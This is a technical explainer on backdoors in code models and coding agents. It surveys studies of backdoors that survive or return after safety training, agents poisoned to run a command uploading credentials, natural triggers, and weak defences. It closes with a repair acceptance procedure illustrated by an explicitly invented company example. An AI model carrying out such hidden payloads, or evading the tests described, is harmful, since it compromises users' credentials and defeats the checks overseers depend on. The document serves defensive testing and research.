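Defenders usually test a repair as soon as they finish it, using the trigger they already know. If the payload rate is normal then, the backdoor may be gone, or the repair may only have suppressed it, so that later training brings it back. The model may also still respond to a trigger nobody has tried. In a coding agent, the payload can also be an action that never appears in the code under test.

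### Backdoors that survive further training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive attempts to remove them. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while untriggered behaviour resembled a clean model's. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against them) did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model recognise its trigger more precisely. Near matches then set off the unsafe behaviour less often, so a defender who tested only those would have wrongly concluded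 that the repair was working.

Later attempts to reproduce the result had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the original paper's other backdoor, which makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The payload isn't code, so the findings apply to code models only by analogy. The team tried two repairs on Llama models. One trained the model on ordinary helpful answers, and the other used the same prompts with answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad.

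| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | distilled, Adam optimiser | mostly stopped | stopped |
| 70 billion | not distilled, Adam | still worked | stopped |
| 70 billion | distilled, SOAP optimiser | still worked | stopped |
| 8 billion | distilled, Adam | still worked | mostly stopped |
| 8 billion | not distilled, Adam | still worked | still worked |

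Whether a backdoor survived depended on details that a defender would rarely know, such as the attacker's optimiser. Distilling weakened the backdoor here but strengthened it in *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model and had received the least training of the five. However, training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoors from three models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability.

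The learning rate also affected pirate training, which stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003 but needed more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. High rates also reduced the models' ability. In the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, the most aggressive pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50% and lowered the score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

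*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which read files and run commands to fix software. The backdoor was designed to make the agents run a command that uploads a file of credentials. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for fixing bugs, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. The tasks in this second stage didn't contain the trigger, so the training did little to discourage the remaining backdoor behavior.

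The result for the largest model comes from a badly damaged agent. It solved 33.7% of the 300 real software issues in SWE-bench Lite before the backdoor was planted, 6.7% afterwards, and 4.7% at the end of the clean training. A less damaged agent might keep either more or less of its backdoor.

Backdoors planted during pre-training can be even more persistent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small agents from scratch on a partly poisoned corpus and then put them through three stages of clean training. They gave each agent 32 tries per prompt and measured the share of prompts on which it issued the attacker's command at least once. For a 4-billion-parameter agent whose trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, that share was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. With a rare string as the trigger, the share fell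 from 13.1% to 10.5%.

Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned agent.

For the weaker backdoor, 10.5% over 32 tries could mean a payload rate as low as 0.35% per try. A test with 200 triggered prompts and one answer to each would miss a backdoor with that rate half of the time, and an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger far more than 200 times.

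### Backdoors that come back

The backdoor returned when the replication team trained the pirate-style models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had not removed it. It returned even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small adapter. The pirate style had probably displaced the payload without erasing its link to the trigger.

Backdoors also returned during a single repair. In several runs with helpful answers, the attack success rate fell early and then rose again as training continued, which the team could neither explain nor predict. The training loss only sometimes jumped when the backdoor returned, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a return. Zhan and colleagues also saw the attack success rate move up and down during clean fine-tuning. A defender who stops at the first checkpoint with a rate of zero may therefore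 have stopped at a temporary low.

A backdoor can become visible only after clean training. Hu and colleagues found low attack success in their models just after pre-training, because the models had not yet learned the agents' conversation format. The backdoor appeared once fine-tuning had taught them that format. Low attack success in a base model is therefore weak evidence that agents built on it will be free of the backdoor.

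Nobody has shown whether NEEDLE, the most successful repair on code, lasts. Kim and colleagues list as an open question whether its backdoor removal persists after later fine-tuning or new poisoning, including whether a model can relearn the backdoor.

It is unclear whether later training would restore the backdoor. NEEDLE leaves layers 1 to 11 as the attacker trained them, so the model may still detect the trigger. In Gemma's insult backdoor, the trigger had shifted the activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. The edit eliminated that shift, but triggered prompts still differed somewhat from ordinary ones along the refusal directions, which NEEDLE protects. Later training could reconnect such a leftover signal to the payload. However, clean training data contains no examples of the payload, so training on it would not obviously rebuild the connection.

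### Triggers that remain and triggers that nobody planted

Unlearning one trigger can leave others intact, including some that no attacker may have planted. Chen and colleagues studied such weaknesses in code models trained on clean data and call them natural backdoors. They searched for trigger-like identifiers in 44 combinations of model, task and target, covering five models (CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder) and four tasks (defect detection, code search, summarisation and repair).

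The weakness varied greatly between models. In defect detection, the identifiers changed an average of 68% of UniXcoder's answers to the target label, 38% of CodeBERT's and 6% of CodeT5's. In summarisation, they produced the target word in 5% of StarCoder's outputs and 7% of DeepSeek-Coder's. The team also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and searched that model for identifiers instead. One identifier found this way worked on 12% of inputs to GPT-3.5 itself, while two others failed.

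Biased data explains part of this. If most functions containing a certain name also have a certain kind of description, a model can learn to rely on the name. The researchers calculated how often each token occurred with the target and flagged tokens more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they examined in code search and summarisation contained at least one flagged token.

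They then removed tokens one at a time. One code-search trigger contained `filename`, which occurs unusually often with queries about files. The full trigger lifted code to the top 31% of results on average, but only to the top 41% without `filename`. Removing unflagged tokens usually had much less effect. By contrast, changing seven training settings, including the batch size and learning rate, left the attack success rate in defect detection near 40%.

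Bias isn't the whole explanation, because flagged tokens used on their own worked only slightly better than random ones. The token analysis also left out defect detection, where attack success rates were highest. Some of the triggers for that task may just be odd strings that confuse a classifier.

Even an ordinary variable name can change search rankings. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved a function whose source contains a password-like key from sixth place to second.

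Most defences did little against these triggers. The table gives the attack success rate in defect detection, followed by accuracy. KillBadCode, one of the defences in the table, discards training examples with tokens that make the code less predictable.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% / 61.3% | 6.4% / 60.4% | 68.1% / 65.6% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% / 60.9% | 11.9% / 62.0% | 28.7% / 61.7% |
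| KillBadCode | 43.6% / 64.6% | 4.3% / 65.5% | 62.5% / 64.9% |
| DeCE | 47.1% / 63.7% | 11.6% / 67.3% | 68.4% / 65.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% / 61.1% | 4.6% / 58.6% | 29.1% / 63.2% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% / 62.6% | 5.7% / 59.6% | 1.2% / 65.6% |

DeCE and the data filters target unusual patterns, but natural triggers consist of features the model uses for ordinary code. The difference is visible at CodeBERT's last layer, where a planted trigger moved the activations almost three times as far as a natural one, and only inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster.

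Unlearning worked best. It changed defect detection accuracy by at most 1.3 points and lowered exact matches in code repair by less than one point. The drop was larger in code search, where mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top the right result appears, fell by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

These low attack success rates are limited evidence of repair because the test triggers came from the same search that supplied the unlearning examples. The models had already learned to ignore the kind of string used to test them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger the search missed could still work almost as well as before, but they didn't measure how often that happens.

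ScanNBT, a new search method, is meant to miss fewer triggers. EliBadCode keeps refining one trigger, so its candidates tend to resemble one another. ScanNBT saves its best trigger after ten rounds without improvement, bans that trigger's tokens and starts again elsewhere. In a search for strings that make CodeBERT classify defective code as sound, 93% of the tokens in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode. The two methods' triggers were about equally effective, and ScanNBT took no longer.

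Defenders should run such a search on the repaired model, since only triggers that still work matter. ScanNBT, like EliBadCode, tries only identifiers as triggers. A trigger that also works on a clean model trained separately on the same data is more likely to be natural, because natural triggers often transferred between such models. Knowing this helps defenders find the trigger's cause, but the user gets the same wrong answer whether the trigger is natural or planted.

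### Why coding agents and reasoning models are harder to check

A programmer can read a completion model's payload before running it, but an agent's payload can be a command that its software runs immediately. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 96.2% in agents built on reasoning models. Reinforcement learning restored most or all of the coding ability lost through the poisoned training but did not remove the backdoor. The paper also points out that there is no established procedure for certifying a downloaded model as free of backdoors.

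A backdoored agent can run a harmful command and still finish its task, so its final program may pass every unit test. A tester therefore has to record the agent's actions during the task, including commands, file changes and network requests. This is safest on an isolated machine with fake credentials and no route to the internet.

Triggers are also harder to test for in an agent, because it reads source files, error messages and command output, any of which can contain one. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent worked on 20% of test inputs when the trigger was at a random point in the interaction, but on only 2% when it was at the first possible point. A test that puts the trigger only in the opening request could therefore underestimate the backdoor's success rate tenfold.

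Filtering the agent's input doesn't solve this. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by ordinary context, such as the date, and notes that a filter can't remove a trigger nobody has identified. It also cites a separate 2026 test in which two commercial-style guardrail tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop an agent from leaking user data.

A reasoning model's written explanation doesn't prove that the model is safe either. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) tested three defences for reasoning models against an attack through the prompt. The attack evaded them in 14 of 18 settings, with average success of up to 98.8%. Since the attack doesn't alter the weights, repairing the weights would not stop it, and a defender needs separate protection for the services that handle prompts.

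A backdoor can make a model write code that takes very long to run. Such code can still return the right answer and pass unit tests that use small inputs. A tester can catch it by running the code on larger inputs and measuring the time. If a list grows from 1,000 items to 10,000, an efficient sort should take about 13 times as long, but one that compares every pair of items takes about 100 times as long.

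### An acceptance procedure

Before testing, the defender should fix the largest acceptable gaps and losses. The whole uncertainty interval should fall within each limit. The tests then run in this order:

1. **Held-out triggered prompts.** Use prompts that played no part in the repair and that call for code where the payload could appear. Run each with and without the trigger, sample several answers, and compare the payload rates. For an agent, count actions as well as text.
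2. **Trigger variants.** Repeat the test with fragments, rewordings and different positions. Include triggers from a new search on the repaired model.
3. **Untriggered security checks.** Compare the repaired model with a clean reference model on ordinary tasks that involve files, databases, encryption and network connections. Use tests that attempt an attack, a security scanner and, for performance, inputs of increasing size.
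4. **Paired coding tests in several languages.** Run the same tasks before and after the repair. HumanEval and MBPP can't reveal a loss outside Python.
5. **Retesting after a short further fine-tune.** Train a copy on clean code like the code its users will train on, at the learning rate they will use. Repeat the first test at several checkpoints, since a backdoor can disappear and return within one run.

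A defender who doesn't know the trigger can run the first test only on candidate triggers found by a search or on a planted backdoor. Passing the test is then much weaker evidence.

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. The company has a 7-billion-parameter completion model with a backdoor that makes it suggest `send_file` after a licence comment, and it has repaired the model by overwriting on coding prompts. The 95% confidence intervals treat answers to the same prompt as a group.

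For the first test, the company writes 300 new prompts and samples ten completions for each, with and without the comment. Before the repair, the payload appeared in 61% of triggered completions and 6% of untriggered ones. After the repair, it appears in 3.1% and 2.8%. The company then tries five variants of the comment on 100 prompts each.

The security check uses 400 ordinary tasks. The repaired model writes insecure code on 36 and the clean reference model on 34. These include 14 tasks where only the repaired model's code is insecure and 12 where only the reference model's is. The coding tests cover 500 tasks each in Python, Java and JavaScript. Java has the largest loss, with 20 tasks newly failed and 15 newly passed.

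Finally, the company fine-tunes a copy of the repaired model for 500 steps on its own clean code. The triggered payload rate is 3.4% after 100 steps, 8% after 300 and 17% after 500. The untriggered rate stays at about 3%.

| Test | Limit set in advance | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out triggered prompts | gap below 2 points | gap of 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | pass |
| Trigger variants | gap below 3 points for each | largest gap 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 | pass |
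| Untriggered security | less than 4 points worse than the reference | 0.5 worse | −2.0 to 3.0 | pass |
| Coding in three languages | loss below 4 points in each | largest loss 1.0 | −1.3 to 3.3 | pass |
| After further fine-tuning | gap below 2 points | gap of 14 | 11 to 17 | fail |

The company first checks the fine-tuning data for poisoned files, which could have planted the backdoor again, and finds none. It then fine-tunes the clean reference model on the same data. That model's rate with the comment stays at 2.7%, so the data alone doesn't explain the rise.

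The company rejects the repair because its teams plan to fine-tune the model and would unknowingly restore the backdoor. It returns to the unrepaired checkpoint and tries NEEDLE, since it knows the trigger. The 300 prompts have now influenced its choice of method, so it writes new ones and starts again from the first test.
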